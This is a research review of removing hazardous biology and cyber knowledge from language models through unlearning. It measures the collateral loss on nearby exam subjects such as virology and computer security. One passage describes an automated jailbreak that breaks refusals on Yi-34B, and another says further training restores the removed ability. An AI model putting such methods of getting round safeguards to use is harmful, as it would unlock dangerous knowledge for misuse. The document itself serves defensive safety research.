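# Collateral Damage from Removing Hazardous Knowledge in Language Models: Measured Effects on Biology, Medicine, Chemistry and Coding

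## What is removed, what should remain, and how the damage is counted

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and explain that most early work was meant to satisfy privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can demand the erasure of their data even after a model has learned from it. More recently, researchers have used the same methods on large language models to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network.

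Collateral damage is the unwanted loss of harmless knowledge when hazardous knowledge is removed. For example, a model that loses the laboratory methods for reconstructing a virus may also lose what an undergraduate learns about viruses. Most published measurements of this damage come from small models with publicly available weights, so they may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### Forget set and retain set

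An unlearning method needs examples of what to remove, and these texts make up the forget set. A retain set of harmless texts holds the model's other knowledge in place during the process. Most methods combine the two into a single quantity and adjust the model's weights to make it small. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, apart from an optional penalty for straying far from the original weights:

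J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r

Here L_f is a removal loss, which falls as the model loses the knowledge in the forget set, and L_r is the model's average error on the retain set. The two λ values set how much weight forgetting gets relative to error on the retain set. In gradient ascent, the crudest version, L_f is the normal training error with a minus sign in front, so the procedure pushes the model to get the forget set wrong. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient ascent over all the weights tends to disrupt irrelevant knowledge along with the target. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method used for many of the measurements on hazardous knowledge, instead scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set. Whatever the method, nothing directly protects knowledge that is closely related to the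 forget set but missing from the retain set.

The effects of removal depend on the texts used. Most later studies build on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its forget set for biology came from the PubMed papers used to write its exam questions on biosecurity. Its retain set for biology sampled papers across general biology, excluding the forget papers and any that matched a list of hazardous keywords. For computing, Li, Pan and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "fuzzing", "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing". They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detail about offensive cybersecurity and kept only those rated 9 or higher. The computing retain set came from searches for terms such as "databases" and "operating systems".

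Li and colleagues ultimately used neither retain set. RMU worked better when the retained text had little in common with the forget set, because similar text made the model relearn what RMU had just removed, so they used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. They acknowledge that Wikitext alone does not specify exactly which biology RMU should remove and which it should keep.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of removal by their ideal result. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, and ideally yields the model that the developer would have got by training on everything except the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, aims to remove the whole concept that the examples illustrate, so the ideal is a model trained the same way but without any of the texts that carry the concept. They put dangerous knowledge under unlearning, since nobody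 can list every text from which a model learned it.

The distinction matters for collateral damage because a text can also affect what a model learns about related subjects. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term cross-influence for the change in a model's chance of getting one example right when another example is removed from the training data. A specialist paper on influenza presumably has some cross-influence on elementary questions about influenza. If so, even a model that had never seen the hazardous texts would be somewhat worse at related subjects, and only the loss beyond that is due to a flawed unlearning method. Almost no study can separate the two losses. Researchers mostly start from large pretrained models whose training data they do not control, so they compare the unlearned model with the original and measure both losses together.

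### Why delete instead of teaching the model to refuse

Developers' main safeguard against misuse is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, and a user who finds the right wording (a jailbreak) can get at it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters. They took two prompts that it refused, one on virology and one on hacking, and ran an automated search for strings of nonsense text that would break the refusal. The search succeeded in under 50 steps on each prompt. On the unlearned version of the model, it produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two prompts on one model only illustrate the reasoning for removal, which is that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

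A model may still hold hazardous knowledge after unlearning. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit research group that led the project, writes in its plain-language summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning removes this knowledge "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues are more careful in the technical paper. They allow that their method may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers of the network, and they found that further training on the computing forget set restored the lost ability. Xu and colleagues use the term "behavioral suppression" for cases where an answer is blocked but its source remains recoverable, to distinguish them from actual removal. The argument for unlearning is therefore strongest when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, and weak for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

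A model that refuses hazardous requests can still explain a virus to a student who asks an innocent question, but a model that has lost the knowledge can help neither the student nor an attacker. Li and colleagues propose to reduce this harm through structured access, in which the public gets the unlearned model and approved virologists or security professionals get the original. A nursing student or the system administrator of a small firm would presumably still be using the unlearned model, and the measurements are meant to capture what such users lose.

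### The two exams

Most studies use the same pair of tests. One, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures the hazardous knowledge that should be removed. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The evaluator counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

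More than half of the biology questions (689 of 1,273) cover dual-use virology, enhanced pandemic pathogens or viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells). The computing questions cover the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance through finding and exploiting a weakness to keeping control of the machine. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that it could help, as Li and colleagues point out, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

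The second exam measures the knowledge that should remain. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, known as MMLU. It has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and world religions. Like the first exam's, each question has four options. Students gathered the questions from freely available sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. People without special training, recruited online, got 34.5% right, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 90%.

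Most of the 57 subjects have nothing to do with weapons. About ten lie close enough to the removed material for unlearning to put them at risk:

| MMLU subject | Topics it covers | Removed field nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | epidemiology, coronaviruses, retroviruses, herpesviruses | biology |
| College biology | cell structure, molecular biology, ecology | biology |
| Medical genetics | genes and cancer, common chromosome disorders | biology |
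| Anatomy | central nervous system, circulatory system | biology |
| Clinical knowledge | spot diagnosis, joints, abdominal examination | biology |
| College medicine | introductory biochemistry, sociology, reasoning | biology |
| Professional medicine | diagnosis, drug treatment, disease prevention | biology |
| College chemistry | analytical, organic, inorganic and physical chemistry | chemistry |
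| College computer science | algorithms, systems, graphs, recursion | computing |
| Computer security | cryptography, malware, side channels, fuzzing | computing |

The questions are mostly textbook material. One of the anatomy examples from Hendrycks and colleagues is about the embryological origin of the hyoid bone. Their computer security example covers something defenders need to know, which is why antivirus software would have missed an attack through Heartbleed, a famous flaw in widely used encryption software.

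### Three levels of hazard

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red levels. Green covers general biology and general computer security, such as the facts that mitochondria power the cell and that ransomware is a type of malware. Red is the knowledge of real concern, such as a recipe for smallpox or the ability to attack a power grid. Yellow is in between and includes expert virology, such as reverse genetics (rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence), and the skills that lead up to finding software vulnerabilities, such as reverse engineering. They aim to remove red knowledge by removing yellow, while keeping as much green as possible.

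WMDP consists entirely of yellow questions, because a public exam on red knowledge would itself spread that knowledge. The yellow questions therefore serve as a proxy for red knowledge. Li and colleagues had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after the removal. This is reasonable evidence that the proxy works for biology, but it comes from one small model, and the paper has no similar check for computing.

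Collateral damage is hard to count because some people have legitimate uses for yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on viral vectors has significant benefits for gene therapy, but they include it among the hazards because they judge that wide public access to it would bring little value and could do harm. If a model loses its knowledge of viral vectors, its WMDP score falls and the removal counts as a success, but for a graduate student in gene therapy the same loss is collateral damage. Measurement cannot settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about who should have the knowledge.

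The border between yellow and green is just as unclear. WMDP contains 271 computing questions in a category named "Background Knowledge" and 127 chemistry questions under "General Knowledge". Fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until it crashes, is routine for both defenders and attackers. It is the first search term in the computing forget set and also a topic in MMLU's computer security exam. Someone could fairly argue that successful removal should lower the score on that exam by a few points. But Li and colleagues count the losses they measured in virology and computer security as a sign that the method removed too much.

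Formal definitions of unlearning do not settle what should be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a forget set which samples only part of a concept does not uniquely specify the concept, and this is normally the case with hazardous knowledge. Barez and colleagues' definition of unlearning for safety requires that performance on tasks unrelated to the forget set not change. Introductory virology is related to a forget set of virology papers, so a method could erase it and still meet that definition. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats the idea that anyone can successfully target topics such as synthetic biology or chemistry for removal as an assumption made by some advocates of unlearning. Later results give that doubt some support. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard methods work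 when the target is distinct from other knowledge, as with the biographies of invented authors in one popular test, but damage harmless neighbouring tasks when the target is dual-use.

Li and colleagues think that most cybersecurity knowledge is equally useful for attack and defence, while some biology knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly offensive and could be removed from a model with little damage to its medical knowledge. If they are right, a loss of a given size is harder to avoid in computer security than in virology.

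The literature mostly follows the convention of Li and colleagues, which treats everything MMLU tests as harmless knowledge and any loss there as collateral damage. This probably overstates the damage slightly in computer security, where the exam and the forget set nominally cover the same subject, and it ignores the legitimate uses of yellow knowledge.

### Two subtractions

With the convention in place, the counting is simple. Close-domain loss is the fall in accuracy on a subject next to the removed material:

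close-domain loss = accuracy on the nearby subject before removal − accuracy on it after

The broad retention score is one accuracy figure over many unrelated subjects, usually the whole of MMLU, and researchers read it through the same subtraction:

fall in broad retention score = accuracy on the whole exam before removal − accuracy on it after

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. An exam has 14,000 questions, including 200 on virology and 100 on computer security. A model loses half of its correct answers in virology, 30 of its 80 correct answers in computer security, and none in the other subjects.

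| Part of the exam | Questions | Right before | Right after | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 200 | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 30 points |
| Computer security | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 30 points |
| Everything else | 13,700 | 8,900 (65.0%) | 8,900 (65.0%) | 0 points |
| Whole exam | 14,000 | 9,100 (65.0%) | 9,010 (64.4%) | 0.6 points |

The close-domain loss is 30 points in both subjects, and the broad retention score has moved by little more than half a point. If the model had happened to pick up 90 extra correct answers among the other 13,700 questions, a change of well under 1%, the broad score would not have moved at all. (Real subjects vary a good deal in size, from 91 to 1,534 questions in the cleaned data that *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses.)

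Raw points can also understate a loss, because a model can score 25% by guessing. The invented model started at 60% in virology, 35 points above chance, and lost 30 points, or 86% of the knowledge the exam could detect. In computer security it started 55 points above chance, so the same 30-point drop was a 55% loss. A weak model that falls from 45% to 25% loses only 20 points, but that is all its measurable knowledge of the subject.

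Scores on small exams are noisy. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 100 test questions each for college chemistry, college computer science and computer security, 135 for anatomy, 144 for college biology, 173 for college medicine and 265 for clinical knowledge. On 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 65% will often score anywhere between 55% and 75%. Researchers use the same questions before and after removal, which reduces this noise, but a fall of two or three points on a 100-question exam is only two or three answers and deserves little weight. A fall of 20 or 30 points is much less likely to be chance.

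Multiple-choice scoring also cannot show whether the model could still explain the answer, because it uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

Most of the evidence on collateral damage comes from subject exams of this kind. Some researchers have instead generated open-ended questions close to the removed material and looked for knowledge holes, meaning harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model does not. Others have trained models from scratch without the hazardous texts, which is called pretraining data filtering. This comes nearest to the ideal comparison that Triantafillou and colleagues describe. Reviews of the method papers also record how many of these losses the papers report.

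## The 2024 reference measurement: exam scores before and after removal

The best-known figures on collateral damage come from Li and colleagues, who wrote the WMDP exam and then tried to make open models fail it. They removed biology and computing knowledge together from each model, but not chemistry knowledge, and used MMLU to measure the effect on harmless subjects.

Li and colleagues released two versions of their paper. The first, from March 2024, uses a method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The second, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year, replaces CUT with RMU and adds a third open model, Mixtral-8x7B. The two methods are similar and damage the same subjects, but the numbers differ, so each figure below is labelled with its method.

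### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from those numbers. RMU interferes with the activations at one chosen layer:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference, and choose a layer. For Zephyr-7B the usual choice is layer 7 of 32.
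2. Draw one random direction u, a list of random numbers scaled to length 1. Multiply it by a constant c. This target stays the same for the whole procedure.
3. Run a batch of hazardous text through the model and measure the squared distance between its activations at the chosen layer and the target c·u. This is the forget loss.
4. Run a batch of harmless text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure the squared distance between their activations. This is the retain loss.
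5. Add the two, with a weight α on the retain loss, and adjust the model to make the sum smaller. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. Then repeat, alternating between biology and computing.

With h for the activations of the model being changed, h₀ for those of the frozen copy, x_f for hazardous text, x_r for harmless text and E for an average over texts, the whole quantity is:

L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

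The first term moves the model's representation of every hazardous passage toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps its processing of other text as it was. The formula doesn't refer to facts or answers, or mark which sentences in a virology paper are dangerous, so a passage explaining what a capsid is gets the same treatment as a protocol if both are in the forget set.

CUT had the same two terms as RMU but a different target. Li and colleagues ran two prompts through the frozen model, one telling it that it was a novice at a topic such as penetration testing and the other that it was an expert, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. CUT then pushed the model's activations on hazardous text from their starting point in the "novice" direction. RMU uses a random direction instead and drops the starting point from the target.

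Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) independently repeated the RMU experiment on Zephyr-7B in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, using c = 6.5, α = 1200 and 500 updates with four passages per batch. The WMDP biology score fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, the computing score from 43.5% to 28.8%, and the overall MMLU score from 58.1% to 56.8%. These results confirm that RMU lowers WMDP scores nearly to the level of guessing with little effect on the MMLU average, but the paper gives no scores for individual subjects.

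Dang and colleagues also found that the damage depends heavily on the settings. A larger c lowered both WMDP and MMLU scores further. Standard RMU worked only at layers 3 to 10, because in later layers the activations are already longer than the target and the forget loss does not shrink. They therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the length of the original activations. After Adaptive RMU at layer 7, Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, scored 26.3% on WMDP biology and 55.7% on MMLU. At layer 11 it scored 27.6% and 35.1%, losing over 20 more points of general knowledge for about the same amount of removal. Any measurement of RMU's damage therefore applies only to the model and settings tested.

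### Scores before and after

The detailed results for CUT cover the four MMLU subjects that Li and colleagues regarded as closest to the removed material. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality in which another model (here GPT-4) grades the answers. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after CUT |
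|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computing | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

After removal, both models scored at about the level of guessing on virology. Yi-34B had scored much higher than Zephyr-7B on computer security, but it fell from 84 correct answers to 46 and ended up below the smaller model.

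Li and colleagues describe college biology and college computer science as preserved, citing a chart for Zephyr-7B. They are right about that model, whose losses of 0.7 and 3 points are noise on exams of this size. The description is much less true of Yi-34B, which lost 15 points in college computer science. That is 15 of 100 questions, and 36% of the model's original score above chance. Yi-34B also lost 6 points in college biology, or about nine of 144 questions, which could be partly luck.

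It is unclear why the larger model's scores fell more. It started with higher scores, so it had more to lose. Li and colleagues also searched over possible retain weights and chose α = 5000 for Zephyr-7B and α = 7 for Yi-34B. These weights are not directly comparable, because the two models' activations may differ in size, but Yi-34B may have been less protected. Two models are too few to show that larger models are more easily damaged.

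The results for RMU on Yi-34B are similar. Virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3% and computer security from 84.0% to 46.0%, while MMLU as a whole fell from 72.6% to 70.6%. The scores before removal differ slightly between the versions, so differences of half a point are not meaningful. RMU roughly halved the fall in the overall average compared with CUT, from 3.9 points to 2.0, but the virology loss grew from 29 points to 35 and the computer security loss stayed at 38.

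### The three older methods

Li and colleagues also tested three existing methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains the model to do badly on the forget set and to associate it with random answers, while a third term preserves the model's behavior on normal text. SCRUB trains a copy of the model in alternating rounds to produce different outputs from the original on the forget set and similar outputs on the retain set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

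| Test (Zephyr-7B) | Original | LLMU | SCRUB | SSD | CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 59.5 | 43.4 | 55.2 | 29.3 |
| WMDP computing | 42.9 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 38.0 | 47.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
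| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 41.5 | 57.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 5.48 | 7.20 |

LLMU and SSD removed more harmless knowledge than hazardous knowledge. LLMU lowered the WMDP biology score by 6 points and MMLU by 13, and left the model unable to hold a conversation. SSD lowered them by 10 and 17. SSD's damage was broad, so the overall MMLU score detects it easily. Among the nearby subjects, college biology fell by about as much as MMLU overall, and virology and computer security fell by less. SCRUB did better, lowering WMDP biology by 22 points and MMLU by less than 7, but it was still far from removing the hazardous knowledge.

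CUT removed far more hazardous knowledge than the other three methods and barely changed the average exam score, but it scored lowest on virology. It would still be the clear choice for a developer who wants the WMDP score at chance. The comparison somewhat favors CUT, though, because SCRUB and SSD were made for image classifiers. Li and colleagues had to adapt both, and they note that SCRUB is known to do poorly when most of the relevant training texts are missing, as was the case here.

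SCRUB's MT-Bench grade is unreliable. The first version of the paper gives it as 7.09 in the main table, which would mean a nearly undamaged assistant, and as 1.43 in the detailed table, which would mean a useless one. SCRUB's MMLU figures also differ between the two tables, though by only 2 points, so the tables probably describe different runs.

### Why the retain set was Wikipedia

RMU protects harmless knowledge only through its retain loss, which protects only knowledge that resembles the retained text. It therefore mattered a good deal that Li and colleagues used Wikitext instead of their own biology and programming retain sets, to keep the model from relearning what RMU had removed.

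The formula may explain why the subject-specific sets cause trouble. Suppose the forget set has a paper on how an influenza strain became more transmissible and the retain set has one on how cells respond to influenza. The two papers use many of the same words in similar sentences. The forget loss pulls the activations for those words to c·u, while the retain loss keeps them where they were. To satisfy both losses, three layers of weights must learn a feature that separates the two papers, and the method does not supply one. Wikitext causes hardly any conflict, because an article about a football season is easy to tell apart from a paper on viral vectors.

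Dang and colleagues tried the subject-specific sets with Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B, at each of 29 layers. At 26 of them, the WMDP biology score stayed at 62% or higher, compared with 63.7% for the original model, so the procedure had almost no effect. At layers 6 and 10, the biology score fell below 30%, but MMLU also fell to about 30%. Layer 8 gave intermediate scores that were bad on both tests. No layer combined a low WMDP score with intact harmless biology, which was the goal of using the subject-specific sets. However, they kept the settings they had tuned for Wikitext, so other settings might have worked better.

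They attribute this to overlap between the retained and forget texts. On average, 20.8% of the single words and 5.5% of the two-word sequences in a retained biology paper also appear in a given forget paper. For computing, the figures are 27.5% and 12.3%. These are hard to interpret without a matching count for Wikitext, since any two English texts share words like "the" and "of". Still, the higher figures for computing fit the view that attack and defence are harder to separate in that field.

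Later researchers have mostly either kept Wikitext or found a compromise. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) keeps it because its content is "presumed unrelated to the forget set", which is a good reason if the aim is a clean removal, but not if the aim is to protect introductory virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tests Wikitext as the easy condition and text from the same field as the hard one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), whose experiments use the small model Gemma-2-2b, reports that the original texts were difficult to work with, especially in biology and for methods other than RMU. Its solution was to have another model turn the texts into questions and answers, and then to retain a mixture of half subject questions and half Wikitext.

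When Wikitext is the only retain set, the protection does not extend to neighbouring subjects. *RA²* (2026) shows this without relying on MMLU's subject exams. It compares unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, with Wikitext as the retain set. Models unlearned with RMU stayed close to the originals on ordinary measures of retained ability (though MMLU fell more on Qwen3-8B), but they lost more performance when the prompt included context from the forgotten field.

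### Was the virology loss intended?

It is reasonable to question whether all of this is damage. WMDP contains 228 questions on dual-use virology, and Li and colleagues deliberately targeted expert knowledge of that kind, so a model's poor score on a virology exam may mean that the method worked as intended.

The intended removal of hazardous knowledge can't explain the whole loss on MMLU's virology exam. The questions are mostly textbook material, which Li and colleagues want a model to keep. Suppose that a third of the exam tests knowledge that ought to go, which is a generous estimate, and that Yi-34B was equally good at both parts. A perfectly precise method would leave it at 57.2% on two thirds of the questions and at 25%, the rate for guessing, on the rest, for a total of about 46%. RMU left it at 22.3%, a result that could be intended only if the whole exam were hazardous.

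The objection is stronger for computer security, because the exam and the forget set overlap. But by the same arithmetic, it would explain the fall from 84% to 46% only if almost two thirds of the exam were material that a developer wants removed. That is implausible for an exam that also tests cryptography and what defenders need to know.

Li and colleagues reported the virology loss as a fault, though they had an incentive to describe it as a success. In the caption to their chart of MMLU subjects, they write that the method "unlearns too much" and removes introductory virology and computer security. The published version's conclusion repeats the point about both subjects and calls for more precise methods.

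They also ran an experiment in which hazard plays no part. They used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget some ordinary MMLU subjects, with textbooks as the forget set, and looked at a neighbouring subject that should have survived:

| Subject removed | Score on it, before and after | Neighbour to keep | Score on it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | College and high school mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
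| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |

Removing international and professional law caused an unintended 34-point loss in jurisprudence, nearly the same as the virology loss on Yi-34B. The size of the unintended loss seems to depend on how close a subject is to the removed material, since econometrics lost only 4 points. On the simplest reading, virology is as close to the WMDP forget set as jurisprudence is to a law textbook.

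The comparison is imperfect because the law forget set came from general textbooks, which probably teach some jurisprudence, whereas the biology forget set consisted of specialist papers. Jurisprudence may therefore have been closer to the law forget set than introductory virology was to the biology one. If so, the virology loss looks worse, because specialist papers were enough to erase elementary material.

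Dang and colleagues got a worse result with Adaptive RMU on the same three subject groups. When they applied it at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the MMLU subjects they meant to keep fell from 58.9% to 39.4%, and they call the unlearning excessive.

Some of the virology loss was surely desirable, because a model that can no longer answer questions on reverse genetics will probably also miss the occasional MMLU question that touches on it. But on these figures most of the loss was undesirable, unless one thinks the public should have no access to virology knowledge at all, which Li and colleagues do not.

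### Scores at and below chance

Yi-34B's 22.3% on virology after RMU and Zephyr-7B's 22.9% after CUT are below the 25% expected from random guessing. A score well below chance would indicate that the model still had some of the knowledge, because it would need some information about which option is correct to avoid that option more often than a guesser does.

These scores are not low enough to suggest deliberate avoidance of the right answers. The virology exam has about 150 four-option questions, so a guesser's score varies by chance by about 3.5 points either side of 25%, and 22.3% is well within the normal range. Yi-34B's score of 57.2% before removal corresponds to identifying the right answer on about 43% of the questions and guessing on the rest. If it could still identify those answers but avoided them, and guessed on the rest, it would score about 14%, which is 8 points below its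 actual score.

A score can also deviate slightly from 25% because a model with scrambled activations may favour one letter regardless of the question. Its score is then the share of questions whose correct answer is that letter. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, uses two checks. It ranks all four options to see whether the right one comes last suspiciously often, and it repeats each question with the options rotated through the four positions. Li and colleagues recorded only the top letter.

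So the model was effectively guessing, either because the knowledge was gone or because it was still in the weights but the model could no longer access it.

Li and colleagues have some evidence for the first. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the internal activations of models treated with CUT, using half of the WMDP questions for training and half for testing. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. If the models had computed the right answers internally but failed to output them, the probes should have detected this.

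However, the way the method works points towards the second. In Zephyr-7B, RMU changes three layers out of 32. The weights after layer 7 are unchanged and keep whatever virology they contained, but they now receive different input. Dang and colleagues work this out formally, assuming that successful unlearning moves every token of a hazardous passage to the target c·u, plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the question was, so the model's output cannot depend usefully on the question, and its scores for possible next words become partly random.

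In a test of this explanation, Zephyr-7B generated 30 tokens in answer to each of the 3,260 biology and computing questions in WMDP. After RMU, the model's preferred next token generally had a lower score than before. On this account, RMU lowers the model's confidence and makes it write wrong or nonsensical text. This would also explain why the probes failed. A probe looks for an answer that the model has computed, and if the later layers receive noise, they never compute one, even with the relevant weights intact.

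Further training restored the lost computing ability, which also fits better with blocked access than with erasure. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues describe the training text as the computing retain set in one place and as the forget set in another. If it was the forget set, the model may have learned the material again. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) notes more generally that an exam score may fall because the model fails to bring out knowledge it could access before, not because it has lost that knowledge.

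If RMU erased particular facts, the collateral damage to virology students would be limited to facts in or near the forget papers. If it scrambles any text that looks like virology, the damage extends to everything they might ask in the field, including topics that no forget paper discusses. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compares the WMDP computing questions with the forget set and estimates that the texts teach the answers to only about 10 to 15% of them. RMU nevertheless brings scores on the whole exam close to chance, so if the estimate is right, RMU disrupts the model's reasoning across computer security, whatever the texts taught. The percentage could be far off, because it rests on a sample of five questions that had seemed to match the forget set, of which only one did. The general conclusion is still plausible, and it agrees with the virology result, where a forget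 set of research papers made the model lose the elementary knowledge tested across a whole exam.

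## Virology, molecular biology and medicine under later removal methods

Li, Pan and colleagues called for more precise methods in their 2024 paper because RMU had reduced Yi-34B's virology score to the level of guessing. Several groups have since published methods that they say remove hazardous knowledge with less collateral damage. It is unclear whether the damage to virology, molecular biology or medicine has decreased. The papers discussed below that remove biology knowledge mostly measure what the model retains with one average over all of MMLU, which virology scores barely affect.

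About 150 of MMLU's 14,079 questions are on virology. RMU cost Yi-34B 35 points there, or about 52 correct answers, so a new method that recovered all 52 would raise the MMLU average by less than 0.4 points. If the average were taken over the 57 subject scores instead, the gain would be 0.6 points. A full recovery would be obvious in the virology score, but a partial one might not be, because two models with the same true ability, around 50%, will often differ by five or six points on 150 questions by chance. A new method would need to beat RMU by about ten points on virology, and by more on a 100-question subject, before the gain deserved much confidence.

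Three papers from 2026 give MMLU scores before and after removing hazardous biology knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) tests a new method called UUE. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues) keeps existing methods but changes the forget set, using a procedure called BiForget. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi) tests a method of the same name. All scores are percentages.

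| Model | Method | WMDP biology, before → after | All of MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 64.5 → 37.0 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU, as run for comparison with UUE | 64.5 → 40.9 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| Yi-34B | UUE | 75.3 → 45.2 | 72.6 → 71.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | UUE | 70.8 → 31.6 | 63.1 → 59.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU, original forget set | 71.1 → 28.4 | 63.8 → 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU, BiForget forget set | 71.1 → 26.5 | 63.8 → 62.7 |
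| Llama-3.1-8B | RepSelect | other measure used | 64.0 → 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | RepSelect | other measure used | 78.8 → 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RepSelect | other measure used | 49.7 → 49.5 |

Wang and colleagues report the original Llama-3-8B's scores as 47.2% in biology and 70.8% in computing. They almost certainly swapped the two, since Xu and colleagues measured 71.1% in biology and 47.2% in computing on the same model. The table corrects for this. In the UUE and BiForget experiments, the researchers also removed computing knowledge, apparently from the same copy of the model, so that removal may account for part of the fall in MMLU.

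### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues did not design Adaptive RMU to spare neighbouring subjects. They wanted RMU to work at more of a model's layers. To find out why it failed at the later ones, they measured how strongly the rest of the network reacts to a disturbance. With h for the average activation on hazardous text at one layer, g for the layers that follow and ξ for a fixed disturbance, their noise sensitivity is:

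Φ = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

In the unmodified Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a push that scrambles the output of an early layer has much less effect on a late one, so the later layers need the larger push that Adaptive RMU gives them.

This changes the strength of the intervention but not its target. The retain loss is still the only protection for harmless text. Dang and colleagues judged the unlearning excessive in the tests on law, economics and physics, and those results give no reason to expect that virology would do better.

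### Editing only where harmless text is inactive

The other new methods do try to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge. They all rely on the idea that some directions in a model's internal space matter for processing harmless text, and that an edit avoiding those directions should leave harmless knowledge intact.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, apply the idea to gradients. A gradient is the list of small weight changes that would most quickly alter a loss, and their method computes one for forgetting (g_f) and one for retaining (g_r). When the two point in opposing directions, it adds a penalty:

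R = ((1 − cos(g_f, g_r)) / 2)^γ, and zero when the gradients do not conflict

The cosine is −1 for exactly opposite gradients, so the penalty grows as the conflict does, and γ sets how steeply. A second component trains the model against simulated attempts to recover the forgotten material. Removing the penalty lowered the score for remaining ability from 0.59 to 0.39 on TOFU, a test in which models forget invented authors. However, invented authors are easy to separate from everything else a model knows. The experiment on hazardous knowledge covers only computing, on Zephyr-7B, so it provides no results for virology or medicine. The method also detects conflicts only with texts in the retain set, so if that set has nothing about viruses, damage to introductory virology triggers no penalty.

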